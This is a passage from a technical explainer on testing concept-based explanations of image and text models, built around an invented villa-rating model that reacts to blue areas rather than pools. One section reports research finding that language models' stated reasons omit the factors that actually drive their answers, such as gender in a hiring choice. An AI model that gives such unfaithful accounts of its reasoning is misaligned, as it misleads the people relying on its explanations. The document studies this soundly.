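Here d measures how much the two collections differ, s allows for the limited number of pictures, and λ is the combined error of the best single rule for both collections. The researchers treat λ as negligible because they assume that a word such as "striped" means the same in both.

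To estimate d, they train a simple classifier to tell from the network's internal numbers which collection a picture came from. If it is wrong for a share ε of the pictures, then

d ≈ 2(1 − 2ε).

A classifier that can only guess is wrong half the time (ε = 0.5), so d is 0. If the classifier is wrong a tenth of the time, d is 1.6, and the bound allows the error to be up to 80 percentage points higher on one's own pictures, which makes it nearly worthless as a guarantee.

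The estimate d works better as a warning. Its correlation with the actual change in error was above 0.9 on the artificial pictures and above 0.85 between Broden and a collection of birds, though the latter test involved only those two collections. Computing d takes little work because it needs no concept labels for one's own pictures. If a simple classifier can easily tell Broden's pictures from rental photographs, the rental company should hand-label some rental photographs before it trusts the tags from a pool tagger trained on Broden.

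### When a bottleneck survives bad labels

The other common source of concepts is a vision-language model that labels the task's own pictures. For this case, Schmalwasser and colleagues work out when wrong labels do no harm. Let z be the outside model's label, z* the correct one, p the concept layer's prediction and rⱼ one of the network's internal numbers. Training on the outside labels stops when

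E[(p − z) rⱼ] = 0 for every j.

If the layer has also learned the correct concept, the same must hold with z* in place of z. But

E[(p − z*) rⱼ] = E[(p − z) rⱼ] + E[(z − z*) rⱼ],

and training has already made the first term on the right zero. What remains is the average product of the label error, z − z*, and the internal number. It vanishes if the labels are correct, or if their errors are unrelated to anything the network represents. A labeller that says "boat" whenever it detects water fails this condition, because the network represents water too.

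They tested this on Elements, a set of artificial pictures in which every object has a known colour, shape and texture. The network had learned from pictures with several objects, and the bottleneck had to classify single objects, such as a red striped square. For every version, they trained a final layer as usual. They also tried a final layer with the correct rule, which can't make up for wrong concepts. Under this rule, a picture belongs to the "red striped square" class if the concepts "red", "striped" and "square" are all present.

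| How the concept layer learned | Concepts right | Trained final layer | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, single objects | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct labels, several objects that all share the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Correct labels, several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Correct labels, very different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Single objects, 25% of labels flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
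| Single objects, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Single objects, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Single objects, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained final layer was almost perfect every time, so its accuracy could not distinguish good concepts from bad ones. With the correct rule, the concepts learned from very different pictures scored 21 per cent and those learned from Grounding DINO's labels scored 4 per cent, against about 3 per cent for guessing. Grounding DINO rarely detected the concepts in these drawings. Its 85 per cent in the first column is probably high because most concepts are absent from most pictures, so answering "absent" is usually right.

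The random flips don't strictly satisfy the condition. Flipping turns some ones into zeros and some zeros into ones, so the errors are negative where the concept is present and positive where it is absent. They are therefore related to any internal number that indicates the concept. The concepts can still be recovered because flipping a quarter of the labels moves the predicted probabilities from 0 and 1 to 0.25 and 0.75, which fall on opposite sides of a 0.5 threshold.

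Schmalwasser and colleagues propose ranking labellers by the correlation between label errors and internal numbers. On Elements, the average correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, so they call Grounding DINO the preferred labeller under this criterion. The last column of the table gives the reverse order. The three averages are almost equal, and a correlation doesn't reflect how large or frequent the errors are. The measure is therefore a bad way to choose between labellers, but it is useful for detecting systematic errors, which it also found in all three labellers on photographs of birds.

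Only some of this applies to the rental company's surrogate. A bottleneck's concept layer learns to predict the outside labels, so random errors in them largely average out. The surrogate uses those labels as predictors, so random errors shrink its weights however many photographs there are. Systematic errors distort both. For the surrogate, it matters whether the errors correlate with the explained model's score. The company can check this without access to the network's internal numbers by comparing the found and missed pools. Giving the surrogate the hand labels serves the same purpose as the correct rule.

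### Correcting the results with hand labels

Dividing by a factor works only for random errors. Two families of methods also handle systematic errors, even when their cause is unknown. Both combine machine labels for every case with hand labels for a random sample.

*Design-based supervised learning*, which *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced, replaces each label with a corrected value:

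1. Choose the photographs to label by hand at random, and record each one's chance π of selection.
2. Train a small model m to predict the hand label from the machine's tag and the other columns. Split the data into parts, and make the predictions for each part with a model trained on the others.
3. For each photograph, calculate

   z̃ = m + (r/π)(z* − m),

   where r is 1 if the photograph has a hand label z* and 0 if not.
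4. Use z̃ in the analysis in place of the tag.

Suppose the company labels a fifth of its photographs by hand, so π = 0.2, and m is 0.87 for a photograph with a "pool" tag. Without a hand label, the photograph is assigned the value 0.87. If a hand label confirms the pool, the value is 0.87 + 5 × 0.13 = 1.52. If the hand label shows no pool, the value is 0.87 − 5 × 0.87 = −3.48. The last two values look absurd individually, but each hand-labelled photograph represents five, and the averages are correct even if m is a poor model.

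The method is meant for labels that serve as the outcome of a regression. The company can still use it for one yes-or-no feature, because the average score of the pool photographs is

Σ z̃ f(x) / Σ z̃,

and the average for the others is the same expression with 1 − z̃. A surrogate with several features multiplies the columns by themselves and by one another, and values such as −3.48 would distort those products.

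*Prediction-powered inference* corrects the result of the analysis instead of the labels. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) showed how to get valid confidence intervals this way without assuming anything about the labelling model. In the simplest case, the result is an average, such as the share of photographs with a pool. The tagger tagged 27.5 per cent of the photographs as having one. In the hand-labelled sample, the employees counted 30 per cent and the tagger 27.5 per cent, so the corrected share is 27.5 + (30 − 27.5) = 30 per cent.

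For regressions, the original method corrects the loss that the fitting minimises. Kluger and colleagues point out that this can break down when the machine labels are predictors, because the corrected loss may no longer have a single lowest point. They recommend an older and simpler relative called *predict-then-debias*, which corrects the weights directly. It suits a surrogate well:

1. Label every feature by hand for a random 200 of the 1,000 photographs.
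2. Fit the surrogate to the machine's tags for the other 800.
3. Fit it to the machine's tags for the 200.
4. Fit it to the hand labels for the same 200.
5. Calculate, for each weight,

   corrected weight = machine (800) + hand (200) − machine (200).

Suppose the weights for "pool" in steps 2 to 4 are 0.24, 0.26 and 0.33. The corrected weight is 0.24 + 0.33 − 0.26 = 0.31. The 200 photographs happened to show a slightly stronger association than the rest, which raised both weights calculated from them. Subtracting one from the other removes some of this chance effect.

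With the tagger that responds only to blue, steps 2 and 3 both give 0.50, so they cancel and leave only the hand-labelled weight. The company then gains nothing from the other 800 photographs, but it doesn't report 0.50 either. The corrected weight still measures only an association.

To get an interval, one draws 1,000 photographs from the table with replacement and repeats steps 2 to 5 on them. One does both about 2,000 times and takes the middle 95 per cent of the results. If the employees labelled whole villas rather than single photographs, one has to draw whole villas too, or the interval will be too narrow.

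Bad machine labels can make the plain versions of these methods less precise than the hand labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this for prediction-powered inference by adjusting how far the result relies on the machine. Kluger and colleagues do the same with a number ω for each weight:

corrected weight = ω × machine (800) + hand (200) − ω × machine (200).

At ω = 0 only the hand labels count. With the best ω, the variance compared with hand labels alone is

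1 − (1 − π)ρ²,

where π is the share of photographs with hand labels and ρ is the correlation between each photograph's influence on the weight under the two kinds of label. With π = 0.2 and ρ = 0.8, the interval is 30 per cent narrower. With ρ = 0.3, it is only 4 per cent narrower, and the company might as well ignore the tagger. In seven experiments on real data, most of them with machine-labelled predictors, the corrected weights centred on the right values, and their 90 per cent intervals contained those values about 90 per cent of the time or slightly more.

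### When the hand labels are wrong too

All of this treats the hand labels as correct. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, extend design-based supervised learning to the common situation in which two people label a sample and an expert settles only some of the cases. The correction then happens twice. The expert's decisions first correct the two people's labels:

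M = μ + (v/ρ)(A − μ).

Here A is the expert's decision, μ predicts A from everything else known about the case, v is 1 if the expert looked at the case, and ρ is now the chance that the expert would look at it. M then replaces the hand label z* in the formula for z̃.

Experts tend to spend their time on disagreements, but the method also requires them to check some cases on which the two people agree, to find out how often both are wrong. At the rental company, a manager could review most of the photographs on which the two employees disagree and a random fifth of the rest. In tests on simulated data and on Wikipedia discussions, using the unreviewed human labels in this way cut the typical error by 10 to 17 per cent compared with using only the expert's decisions, provided those labels contained useful information.

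### How far the conclusions depend on the labeller

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often machine labels lead to a wrong conclusion. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as judging whether a party manifesto leans left or right, and had 18 language models repeat them with several prompts. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, once with human labels and once with each set of machine labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the machine labels produced a significant difference where the human labels didn't, missed one that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction.

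When hypotheses with and without a real difference were weighted equally, conclusions were wrong 31 per cent of the time with labels from GPT-4o, the best model, and about 50 per cent of the time with labels from the smallest. GPT-4o's labels showed a difference in 26 per cent of the cases where there was none and missed 32 per cent of the real ones. Even when they showed a real difference, the estimate of its size was off by 40 per cent on average. In one task, half the conclusions were wrong even though the labels were accurate, with an F1 score of 93 per cent. For several models and tasks, the results were worse than random labelling mistakes at the same F1 score would have produced, which suggests that the mistakes were systematic.

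"LLM hacking" means reaching wrong conclusions because of the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether or not anyone intends it. It is easy to do deliberately. For 94 per cent of the hypotheses where there was no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination reversed its direction in 68 per cent of cases.

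The figures of 31 to 50 per cent somewhat overstate the problem. Two results count as opposite conclusions if one is just inside the usual significance threshold and the other just outside it, even if the estimates are almost equal, and errors were most common near the threshold. The models are also out of date, and current ones should label better. But the problem applies directly to surrogates. With one yes-or-no label and two groups, the test gives the same result whether the label or the group is the predictor, so the groups could be the texts that an explained model accepted and those it rejected.

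Baumann and colleagues also tested the corrections and judged them less favourably than their developers did. Without any correction, combining human and machine labels produced false differences 30 to 38 per cent of the time. Design-based supervised learning and a related method reduced this rate sharply, in the best case to the intended 5 per cent, but missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences. A random sample of 1,000 human labels alone led to fewer wrong conclusions on average than any method that used a language model.

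Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, measured how far the estimated weights were from the right ones and reached a more favourable view. Across four collections of texts, both design-based supervised learning and prediction-powered inference usually came closer to the right weights than hand labels alone. Design-based supervised learning did better on average, but on a collection of misinformation it did worse than hand labels alone at every sample size, and the researchers couldn't find out why. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 hand labels. The labels in these tests were outcomes, so the results provide little evidence about predict-then-debias.

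The rental company's sample of 200 is therefore about the smallest worth using for the correction, and it is too small for rare features. The company should report the corrected weight alongside the weight from the hand labels alone. It should also fit the surrogate separately to the tags of two or three taggers chosen in advance, and publish all the results. If the weight for "pool" is 0.24 with one tagger and 0.50 with another, the company should look at the photographs on which the taggers disagree before giving an owner either number.

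## Testing whether the explained model uses the features

The invented scoring model responds only to large blue areas, yet the surrogate gave pools a weight of 0.30 even when the tags were correct. The company needs other tests to find out whether the model uses the pool or how the pool affects a score. Some require only the extended table, while others require edited photographs or access to the model's internal numbers. The tests that need only the table should come first, because a surrogate that fails them needs repair before anyone runs the rest.

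### Shuffled tags and random columns

An R² on held-out photographs means little without something to compare it with. One comparison uses shuffled tags:

1. Keep each photograph's row of 16 tags together, but give the row to another photograph at random.
2. Fit the surrogate again on 700 photographs and measure R² on the other 300.
3. Repeat this 999 times and count the shuffled versions that do at least as well as the real one.

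If that count is b, the p-value is (1 + b)/1,000. Photographs of one villa tend to have similar tags and scores, so the company should exchange whole sets of tags between villas with the same number of photographs. Otherwise the p-value will be too small.

The same exercise shows why fidelity should be measured on held-out data. On the n rows used for fitting, 16 columns of coin flips reach an average R² of 16/(n − 1), which is 0.02 for 700 photographs but 0.27 for 60. On held-out rows, their average R² is slightly below 0 with 700 fitting rows and much lower with 60.

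Random features computed from the photographs are a stricter baseline. The company can take 16 random directions in an outside image network's internal numbers and turn each into a yes-or-no column with as many ones as the tag it replaces. These columns mean nothing to a reader, but they carry information about the picture, which is why random directions did almost as well as real concepts in bottleneck models. If the named tags reach an R² of 0.45 and the random columns reach 0.40, most of the tags' fidelity has little to do with their names.

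The pool surrogate, with its R² of 0.32, and the surrogate fitted to the tagger that responds only to blue would both easily beat the shuffled versions. Both comparisons test for association, so they cannot distinguish a feature the model uses from one that merely occurs alongside it.

### Looking for a missing feature

*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) presents a test for whether an important feature is missing from an auditor's data. It is meant for auditors who can't run the model behind a risk score but have a table of people with their scores, some features and their later outcomes. Tan and colleagues fit two readable models to the same features, one to predict the score (a surrogate) and the other to predict the actual outcome. They then check whether the two models' errors are correlated. If the scoring model used a missing feature that also helps to predict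 the outcome, both readable models lack it and should make their larger errors on the same people.

For COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, the 95 per cent interval for the correlation was 0.10 to 0.13. For three other scores, concerning loans, police stops and involvement in shootings, no interval exceeded 0.03. A correlation of about 0.1 is small, but other results also suggest that the COMPAS data were missing information. The surrogates' typical error was about 2 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and a random forest was barely more accurate than a linear model. Adding 3,000 people to the data lowered the error only from 2.00 to 1.98.

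For the rental company, the outcome would be the guests' ratings. With "pool" as the only tag, the surrogate is wrong by 0.1 for the 800 photographs that have both a pool and a large blue area, or neither, and by 0.4 for the other 200. If guests like blue too, a model of their ratings will also make its larger errors on those 200 photographs, and the test will show that something is missing. If guests don't care about blue, the two models' errors will be unrelated and the test will find nothing, even though the table lacks the only feature the scoring model uses.

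Tan and colleagues also studied a risk score from Chicago's police, who had released data with 16 features and stated that the score used eight of them. A surrogate fitted to all 16 gave weight to those eight and almost none to the others, which included race and sex, even though the others helped to predict the outcome. Similarly, the weight for "pool" falls to 0 once the table has a column for "large blue area".

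### How a surrogate tree can hide a feature

A feature can be in the table and decide many cases, yet still look unimportant. *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI* (Wilhelm and Zweig, 2024) imagines a bank that rejects all ogres and lends only to elves who earn more than ten coins a month. A regulator demands only the top levels of a surrogate tree so that it stays readable.

The example has six elves and four ogres, and half of each group earn enough. The Gini index of the bank's decisions is 0.42. Splitting by salary lowers it to 0.24, and splitting by species to 0.30, so the tree starts with salary. If the regulator asks for a tree with only one level, species doesn't appear in it.

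Wilhelm and Zweig prove a general rule for banks that require a favourable value on every attribute. If the attributes are independent, the tree starts with the one whose favourable value is rarest. When the share of elves is pₑ and the share of high earners is pₛ, the Gini values after the two splits differ by

2pₑpₛ(pₑ − pₛ),

which is 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.06 here. A bank that chooses the sample can therefore push species down the tree by including more elves. Fixing the sample doesn't entirely solve the problem. With 40 per cent ogres and three criteria, the bank could approve just under 0.6³, or 22 per cent, of applicants without approving a single ogre, and species would still appear only on the third level.

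The complete tree reproduces every decision, so its fidelity is perfect. Leaving out each feature in turn is a better guide to its importance than its position in the tree. Without species, the best tree gets eight of the ten decisions right, and without salary it gets seven, so the two features matter about equally.

Comparing approval rates is an even simpler test. Wilhelm and Zweig point out that it exposes a bank that rejects every ogre, but they expect milder discrimination to be harder to notice. In their milder example, the bank accepts all high earners, rejects all low earners and accepts middle earners only if they are elves. With equally many elves and ogres, up to half of all applicants can be middle earners without species reaching the top of the tree. But if half are middle earners and a quarter are high earners, the bank approves 75 per cent of elves and 25 per cent of ogres,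 and anyone who compares the rates will notice the difference.

### Changing the photograph

Approval rates and average scores show only associations. To measure an effect, the company has to change the photograph and run the scoring model again. The following edits start from a photograph in which the pool is the only large blue area:

| Edit | Pool | Large blue area | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | 0.8 |
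| Replace the pool with a blue tarpaulin | No | Yes | 0.8 |
| Cover the blue water with grey | Yes | No | 0.3 |
| Replace the pool with lawn | No | No | 0.3 |

The blue accounts for the whole 0.5 difference in the score. Removing the pool but keeping the blue leaves the score at 0.8, while covering the blue lowers it to 0.3 even though the pool is still there. Someone who tried only the lawn edit would wrongly attribute the difference to the pool.

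The figure of 0.5 is still useful to an owner who plans to replace the pool with lawn, because the blue will disappear too. Blue water is a *mediator*: the pool causes it and affects the score through it. Sunshine is a *confounder*, because it makes people more likely to photograph the pool and can also affect the score in other ways. An edit that measures the pool's total effect should remove the pool and its blue water but keep the sunshine. A developer who wants to know whether the model recognises pools needs the direct effect, so that edit should remove the pool but keep both the blue and the sunshine.

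Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the average effect of a concept C on a model f as

CaCE = E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)].

Here do(C = 1) means that someone puts the concept into the picture instead of selecting pictures that already have it. Without the "do", the formula gives the ordinary association.

Suppose the pool is the only large blue area in 150 of the 300 pool photographs. Replacing every pool with lawn lowers the scores of those 150 by 0.5 each and leaves the rest unchanged, so the average effect is 0.25. Replacing the pools with tarpaulins gives an average effect of 0. The company needn't edit all 300, because editing a random 100 would give a 95 per cent interval of about 0.20 to 0.30 for the lawn. These averages apply only to photographs that already have a pool. For the full CaCE, the company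 would also have to add pools to the other 700.

Goyal and colleagues compared the two formulas on a network that distinguished horizontal from vertical bars, each either red or green. In one dataset, 60 per cent of the horizontal bars and 40 per cent of the vertical ones were red. Changing a bar's colour had no effect on the network, but the association was 0.21. In another dataset, where the shares were 99 and 1 per cent, the network relied on colour. The effect was 0.58, which the association overstated as 1.00.

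The bars could be recoloured exactly, but editing ordinary pictures required a generative model, which some methods for calculating Shapley values also use. When a generative model was tested on the bars, its edits gave an effect of 0.04 in one dataset where the true effect was 0.39. Inaccurate edits can therefore hide a real effect as well as create a false one.

### What edited texts have shown

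Text is easier to edit than photographs, so researchers have used edited texts to check explanation methods. For *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), paid workers rewrote restaurant reviews to change the description of either the food, the service, the ambiance or the noise. A worker might turn a rude waiter into a friendly one and leave the praise for the lobster unchanged. The collection grew from 2,299 original reviews to 15,089 texts. Five people labelled each text, and for 99 per cent of the edits, a majority agreed that the worker had made the intended change.

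The effect of an edit on a model is its prediction for the edited review minus its prediction for the original. For a BERT model that predicted star ratings, changing the food from bad to good raised the prediction by 1.90 stars on average, and making the same change to the service raised it by 1.42. Human ratings of the same reviews rose by 1.84 and 0.98, so the model gave service too much weight.

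Abraham and colleagues then tested how well explanation methods could predict these effects without the edited reviews. One method was a surrogate like the rental company's, a logistic regression that predicted the model's output from the four labels. The simplest method, *matching*, finds another real review with the labels the edited review would have and uses the model's output for that review. Matching did best overall. Besides matching, only the surrogate and one other method came top on any of the three measures of error.

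Human edits are expensive, so *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) used language models to edit the text instead. The prompt named the concept to change and the confounders to leave alone. On the CEBaB reviews, the average error of the estimated effects was 0.28 to 0.32, compared with 0.52 to 0.70 for various matching methods. Choosing at random among reviews with the right value for the changed concept gave an error of 0.66, so some matching methods had little or no advantage over random choice.

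The benchmark *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, January 2026) reversed this ranking. Its texts come from a process with known causes. For job applications, a program draws values for features such as gender, education and work experience, some of which depend on others. GPT-4o then writes a personal statement from these values, a template and some invented personal details. To measure the effect of gender, the program changes it and recalculates everything that depends on it, and GPT-4o writes a new statement with the same template and details. The correct effect of gender therefore includes any resulting change in education.

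Toker and colleagues ran eight methods on five models, with texts about job applications, diseases and violence against nurses. The table gives four of the results for single predictions. "Correct order" is how often a method correctly indicates which of two changes has the larger effect on an output, so guessing would score about 0.5:

| Method | Error | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by a network trained on the same task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
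| Matching by predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Edits by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept from the model's internal numbers | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The last method was tested only on the disease texts, and only on models whose internals were accessible.

Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well on CEBaB because they imitate human edits well, and CEBaB used human edits as the standard. In *LIBERTy*, an edit also has to reproduce the consequences of a change, and a language model has no information about how strongly gender affects education in the program. But matching had an advantage, because its candidate texts came from the same process as the correct answers. The best matching method had an error of 0.16 when explaining DeBERTa, a text model of the same general type as the network that did the matching, but 0.48 when explaining GPT-4o.

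Before it pays for any edits, the rental company can try matching, which means comparing each photograph of a pool with the most similar photograph without one. It should match on the whole picture as well as the tags, because matching on tags alone can't control for the color blue if the table has no column for it.

### Asking the model for its reasons

When the explained model is a language model, it is easy to ask it why it gave an answer. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, tested whether the reasons such models give are true. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job, and it chose the woman in 74 per cent of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else in the descriptions, it chose the candidate who was now a woman in 70 per cent. Its explanations mentioned age, character and skills,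 but never gender.

To test this more widely, they had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question and write versions with one concept changed or removed. The explained model answered every version 50 times. If P(y) is the probability of answer y before an edit and P′(y) the probability afterwards, the size of the effect is

Σ P′(y) log(P′(y)/P(y)),

which is 0 if the edit makes no difference. A statistical model pooled the results across questions, because 50 answers give only a rough estimate. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the concepts' effects and how often the explanations cited them:

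| Model | Questions about social bias | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

There were only 30 questions of each type, so the scores are imprecise. The 90 per cent interval for GPT-4o on the medical questions runs from 0.05 to 0.65. All three models are also old now. But individual cases show that the stated reasons could be very misleading. For one patient, mental state on arrival affected Claude's answer more than any other concept, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had less than a quarter as much effect. A language model's stated reasons can suggest features to test, but we still need to test whether the explained model uses them.

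### Erasing a concept inside the network

With access to the scoring model's internal numbers, the company can remove a concept there and leave the photograph alone. This assumes that the network represents the concept as a direction. If z is the network's list of numbers for a photograph and c is a direction of length 1, the strength of the concept is c · z. Replacing z with

z − (c · z)c

reduces the strength to 0, and the network's remaining layers then calculate a new score.

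Erasing one concept can weaken a related one. Suppose z = (3, 4), the direction for "pool" is (1, 0) and the direction for "blue" is (0.8, 0.6). The strengths are 3 for "pool" and 4.8 for "blue". Erasing "pool" gives (0, 4), which halves the strength of "blue" to 2.4. If the score falls, the weaker "blue" may be the reason.

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, propose a formula that keeps the other strengths fixed:

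r = z − CG⁺(Cᵀz − t).

The columns of C are the concepts' directions, t lists the strengths they should have afterwards, G is CᵀC, and ⁺ again marks the pseudoinverse. In the example, r is (0, 8), so the strength of "pool" is 0 and that of "blue" is still 4.8. But the second number in r has doubled, and perhaps no real photograph would produce this combination.

Erasing one concept at a time can miss a feature that the model uses. If a photograph shows both a pool and the sea, and either provides enough blue for a high score, erasing one of them leaves the score high. Canizales and colleagues therefore look for sets of concepts. An *abductive explanation* is a set that preserves the prediction when all other concepts are erased, and a *contrastive explanation* is a set whose erasure changes the prediction. Both must be minimal, with no unnecessary concepts. For some pictures that a classifier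 correctly labelled "ship", keeping only the concept "harbour" preserved the label.

Their vocabularies had 150 to 300 concepts, too many to try every combination. To save time, they assumed that restoring an erased concept never moves the model away from its original prediction. Their experiments support this assumption, but a concept that counts against the prediction could violate it. Even with this shortcut, a single picture often had hundreds of explanations. Many recurred, though, and in most of the groups of pictures they studied, ten or fewer explanations were enough to cover every picture.

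Some common explanations contained concepts with no obvious connection to the picture. "Fairy" and "coal" were each among the top five for satellite photographs that CLIP correctly labelled as annual crops. Erasure alone can't show whether the classifier relies on something irrelevant or the direction called "coal" represents something else, such as dark soil.

### When an edit changes too much

Editing a photograph or erasing a concept may change more than the intended feature. For example, replacing a pool with lawn may also alter the shadows or blur the edge of the terrace, and the model may respond to those changes.

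The most direct control is an edit that shouldn't affect the score. The company can have the editor replace a pool-sized patch of lawn with similar lawn and measure how much the score changes. Goyal and colleagues ran a comparable check on coloured digits by randomly assigning a meaningless concept to half the pictures, and measured an effect of 0.003. To check that their method could detect an effect that had to exist, they also changed the digit itself and measured 0.152, where the highest possible value was about 0.2. Failing either check is a good reason to distrust an estimate, though passing both doesn't prove it right.

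Canizales and colleagues used SpLiCE as one of their erasure methods. It first rebuilds the network's internal numbers from a small set of concepts. For the VGG19 classifiers, this rebuilding often changed the prediction before SpLiCE had erased anything, so they stopped using it for those models.

The company should also check what else changed in each edited photograph. When Gat and colleagues used edited reviews to train a matching method, they ran a classifier for each concept and discarded any edit that had changed a confounder. The company can run its tagger on the edited photographs in the same way, but an employee should also look at a sample, because a tagger that mistakes blue areas for pools will still tag the tarpaulin as a pool.

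Averaging over several versions of each edit reduces the effect of accidental differences. Gat and colleagues' best editor had an average error of 0.28 with one version and 0.24 with ten. Averaging doesn't help if every version has the same fault, such as grass that is always unnaturally bright, so the company should also vary what replaces the pool. If the score falls by 0.25 with lawn, 0.24 with stone and 0 with blue tarpaulin, someone should check whether the model is responding to the colour before telling an owner what the pool is worth.

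## Reading and reporting the explanation

The rental company now has three numbers for pools under the invented scoring rule, where scores run from 0 to 1. Each supports a different sentence:

| Evidence | Sentence it supports |
|---|---|
| Machine tags alone | "Photographs that our tagger marked 'pool' scored 0.24 higher on average than the others." |
| Machine tags corrected with 200 hand labels | "We estimate that photographs showing a pool score 0.31 higher on average than those without one (95 per cent interval 0.25 to 0.37)." |
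| Edits to 100 randomly chosen pool photographs | "Replacing the pool with lawn lowered the score by 0.25 on average (95 per cent interval 0.20 to 0.30)." |

The first sentence is about tags, so it would be true even if many of the tags were on awnings. The second is about pools but describes only an association. Only the third describes an effect, and it covers only that edit and photographs that already have a pool. The company should add that replacing the pool with blue tarpaulin left the scores unchanged, or owners will conclude that the model recognises pools.

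"The model likes pools" is much worse than any of these. It suggests that the model recognises pools and prefers them, but the model responds only to large blue areas. It also omits the size of the difference and the fact that a covered pool scored just 0.3. An owner might build a pool because of it, although a blue awning would raise the score just as much. A short sentence that fits the evidence is "Photographs with pools tend to score higher, apparently because of the blue."

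Single words can also imply too much. "Raises" and "because of" imply an effect, and "relies on" implies that the model uses the feature. "Important" can mislead too, because readers may take it to mean association, use or effect.

A sentence about one photograph should also mention the cases the explanation leaves out. For the SLISE result, the company could write: "Your photograph scored 0.8. Among the 800 photographs that fit the same simple rule, scores are 0.50 higher for those with a pool. The other 200 don't fit the rule."

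### Familiar words and misplaced trust

Readable features may make an explanation less faithful, as Björklund and colleagues accepted, and they also make a wrong explanation easier to believe. Nobody has expectations about pixel 238, but an owner who expects a pool to help will accept "pool" as the reason without asking for evidence.

Few studies compare concept-based and input-based explanations directly. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review of studies with clinicians, includes three studies of radiologists reading prostate scans that allow an indirect comparison. In two of them, with ten radiologists each, the explanations scored the importance of the model's inputs. The radiologists in one reported low trust and poor understanding, and those in the other detected lesions no better than before. In the third study, seven radiologists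 used concept-based explanations, with positive results for understanding, trust and the accuracy of their scoring. These results favour concept-based explanations, but those in the third study were also interactive, and the studies differed in design. The review also counts higher trust as a good result, but it is good only if the model is trustworthy.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, measured agreement and accuracy separately. They had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play blackjack with advice from a concept bottleneck model. The players saw different amounts of explanation, and the model came in a more accurate and a less accurate version:

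| Model and explanation | Moves that agreed with the model | Correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate, none | 79.8% | 84.6% |
| More accurate, concepts | 84.5% | 91.0% |
| Less accurate, none | 70.4% | 78.1% |
| Less accurate, concepts | 73.9% | 81.4% |

Showing the concepts raised both agreement and accuracy, with p-values of about 0.04 on one-sided tests. The abstract nevertheless reports no significant gain in accuracy, which is true of letting players change the concepts but not of showing them. Neither result is very secure, because the study had 104 people split into eight groups.

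In a second experiment, 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin photographs. The model diagnosed 70 per cent of these photographs correctly. The doctors agreed with it 81.8 per cent of the time when they left its concepts unchanged, and agreed with its original answer 65.6 per cent of the time when they changed a concept. Furby and colleagues interpret the higher figure as over-trust. But doctors may have changed concepts mainly when they already doubted the answer, and every doctor saw concepts, so the experiment can't show that the concepts caused the over-trust. Half the doctors also saw heatmaps of the photograph. They were more accurate than the other doctors, at 81.7 per cent against 75.0, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

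These results may make non-input features look more useful than they are, because a bottleneck model calculates its answer from the concepts, so someone can change a concept and see how the answer changes. An owner who changes the pool tag sees only how the surrogate's output changes.

### Predicting what the model will do

Asking people to predict the model's output is a stricter test of understanding. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants used concept-based explanations to infer how a model had classified texts. With the paper's own method, they were right 98.3 per cent of the time for beer reviews and 86.7 per cent for news. With an older concept-based method, they were right 83.3 and 78.3 per cent of the time, still better than with no explanation. But they were inferring the same output that the explanation described,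 and a concept such as "praises the taste" can reveal a high rating. Predicting the output for a new photograph is harder and closer to what an owner needs.

Input-based explanations have done less well on this kind of test. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) used artificial explanations that highlighted part of a time series, and moved the highlighting away from the part that mattered. Participants predicted the model's behaviour at close to chance level when the explanations were 70 or 55 per cent correct. An explanation can therefore be more correct by a technical measure without helping the reader more.

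Some researchers use language models instead of human participants. *ConSim* (2025) does this and reports no known earlier work that tested concept-based explanations by how well they help someone predict a model's outputs. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) repeats and extends that work, and warns that a language model can bypass the explanation. If it can guess the output from the text alone, its success reveals little about the explanation. The rental company would do better to show a few owners some new photographs and ask them to predict the scores, with and without the explanation.

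### When readers trust the wrong thing

Readers may miss a problem even when they understand the concepts in an explanation. In *When more precision is worse* (2026), participants didn't seem to care whether a concept-based explanation suggested that an AI system had used the background of a scene in its decisions. An owner might likewise see "blue sky" in a list of features and not realize that it is the best clue to how the scoring model works.

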